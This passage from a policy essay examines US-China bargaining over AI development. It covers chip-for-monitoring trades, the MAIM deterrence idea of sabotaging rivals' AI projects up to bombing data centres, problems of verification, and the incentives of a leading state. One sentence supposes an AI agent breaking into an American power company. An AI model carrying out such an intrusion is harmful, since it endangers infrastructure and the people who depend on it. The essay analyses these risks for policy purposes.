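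However, American chips may be losing their bargaining value. The Nvidia H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under American licences, and Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of them because China is building up its own chip industry. More advanced chips would tempt China more, but they would also help it catch up. Chinese officials may also distrust American monitoring. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door that could let outsiders track or disable it.

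Monitoring imported chips would not show what China did with the chips it made itself. The exchange would also be hard to reverse, because China could stop the monitoring at any time and keep the imported chips. The United States could reduce this risk by delivering the chips in small batches, as Jervis suggested for other exchanges between rivals.

The American and Chinese officials who discuss AI also handle trade, which makes this kind of exchange easier to arrange but might also divert it toward commercial goals. China supplies minerals the United States needs, such as gallium and germanium. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported in November that China's suspension of its ban on exporting them to the United States was about to expire. If Washington relaxes chip controls to get minerals or sell more farm products, it will have less to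 offer in exchange for monitoring.

### Holding back for fear of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of restraint that needs no negotiation. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that each state will hold back from trying to dominate the others by building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

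The sabotage could begin with spying and secret interference in training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on power supplies and finally to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers. They recommend making it safer by building data centres away from cities, making clear how states would escalate and helping each side see the other's projects more clearly.

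MAIM is mainly deterrence. In an implicit trade, one state's restraint depends on the other's. Under MAIM, a state could hold back purely because it feared an attack, even if its rival were racing ahead. If only one state could carry out effective sabotage, only the other would have to hold back.

Every deterrent threat includes a promise not to attack if the other side complies. If the United States and China can sabotage each other, each gives up its bid for dominance and its use of sabotage as long as the other does the same. This is close to an implicit trade, though a hostile one. An agreement between them on where to build data centres or what to show each other would be an explicit trade.

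Whether it could work depends partly on how reliable the sabotage is. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to A, that sabotage would cost it 1 in wasted effort, and that s is the chance that B notices the project and stops it in time. A is deterred only if

s × 1 ≥ (1 − s) × 10,

which means that s must be at least about 91 per cent. If B's response would cost A 10, perhaps because B bombed its data centres, 50 per cent would be enough. Mild sabotage therefore has to be almost certain to succeed, while violent sabotage could deter at lower odds but might start a war.

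*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison between Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. A state deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, when the attack is obvious. Under MAIM, it has to act before its rival succeeds, on evidence that may be wrong.

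*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) focuses on that evidence. Rivals can watch chips and data centres, but a laboratory may advance through better methods that leave no visible sign. False alarms are also dangerous. Suppose a government is watching 50 large AI projects, one of which is a bid for dominance. A sensor that detects 90 per cent of such bids and wrongly flags 10 per cent of ordinary projects will be right in only about 16 per cent of its alarms. If the government acted on every alarm, it would mostly be attacking ordinary companies.

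In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that states can use spies and hackers as well as satellites, and that they should watch for AI carrying out AI research with little human help. Spies could certainly see more than satellites, but laboratories already use AI in their research, so a rival would have to judge how much AI involvement was too much. David Abecassis, who also worked on the pause proposal, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the threat needs clearer limits that apply earlier, while there is still time to respond.

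Sabotage also makes accidents more dangerous. If a training run failed in China, or an AI agent broke into an American power company, the victim might suspect a deliberate attack. The new incident channel could help, but only if the victim believed its rival's denial, and a guilty government would also deny involvement.

### Why would the leader agree?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opposes any agreement to limit AI. AI could greatly increase a state's power, so a state that thinks it is ahead has a reason to keep developing it. Daley similarly concludes that, under his own proposal, the leading state has no incentive to take part in monitoring if a large lead brings a lasting advantage.

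The earlier table suggests a partial answer. If A has a 70 per cent chance of being first, it loses 1.2 from a warning agreement while B gains 5.2. If B also gave A something worth 2 to each of them, both would still benefit overall. China, for example, might accept more monitoring than the United States did, but this would work only if the extra monitoring did not expose so much that China preferred secrecy.

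A leading state might also want information about its rival. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials say that talks on AI safety give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for the United States to talk, but it would also make China more careful about what it said.

Confidence can also help start talks. Chan thinks Trump feels freer to approve them because he believes the United States is ahead in AI. So far, that confidence has led to a hotline and a dialogue, which require few concessions. Trump may not feel as free to accept limits that would reduce the U.S. lead.

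### Companies and countries outside the bargain

Private companies own most of the leading models and many of the data centres, and their government's promise does not by itself bind them. Daley's plan would require each state to pass laws that bind them. The United States has relied so far on an accord that six technology companies signed voluntarily. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027.

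Those auditors might later supply some of the records that an international agreement needed, but China would have little reason to trust them unless its own experts could check their work. The INF Treaty provides a precedent for foreign inspection at a private company, since Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a plant owned by Hercules. AI companies would worry more about inspectors who needed access to their computing records than about inspectors at a gate.

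AI training in other countries could also undermine an agreement between the United States and China. An American or Chinese company could train a model in a third country, or a country outside the agreement could train its own. Daley says a real agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host advanced chips and cloud services. The new American rules on overseas data centres deal with the same problem, since a Chinese company can rent chips abroad that it cannot buy at home.

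The United States and China could still make a useful start on their own. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American and Chinese companies as far ahead of the rest of the world in developing the most advanced AI models, so other countries would need time to catch up. The agreement could let both states reconsider their limits if another country came close, much as the naval treaty of 1936 made its lower gun limit depend on whether other powers accepted it. The INF Treaty had no such provision for China's missiles, and those missiles later gave Washington a reason to leave.

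### If a short lead is decisive

A lead of a few months might be enough to win if AI could quickly improve itself or disable a rival's defences. This possibility is the most serious objection to an AI bargain, because it affects both the value of an agreement and the temptation to break it.

Warning can be just as attractive in advance when a lead would be decisive. If neither state knows who will be first, both have reason to fear losing, and the loser's losses may rise by as much as the winner's gain. Warning becomes much less attractive to a state once it realises that it is about to win. In the formula for the value of warning, p is then close to 1, so by warning the leader would give up almost all of g and gain almost nothing.

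The leader would also have a strong reason to cheat. As the breakout example in the first section showed, a nearly decisive head start can make cheating worthwhile unless discovery is almost certain. No method of monitoring AI has been shown to come close to that certainty against a state that is trying to hide its violations.

A short lead in AI might not be decisive. *A Costly Illusion of Control* disputes the common view in Washington that whoever first builds AI with general human abilities will win. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, and this did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because AI, unlike a nuclear bomb, might help its owner design a better version.

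The possibility of a decisive lead can affect governments even when they aren't sure of it. If the United States thought a secret advance had a 10 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 100, and otherwise expected a gain of 6, its average gain from secrecy would be 15.4. It would then reject a warning agreement even if both countries were equally likely to advance first, unless it expected to lose at least as much from a surprise by China. Daley therefore thinks reciprocal warning is most plausible while neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will last.
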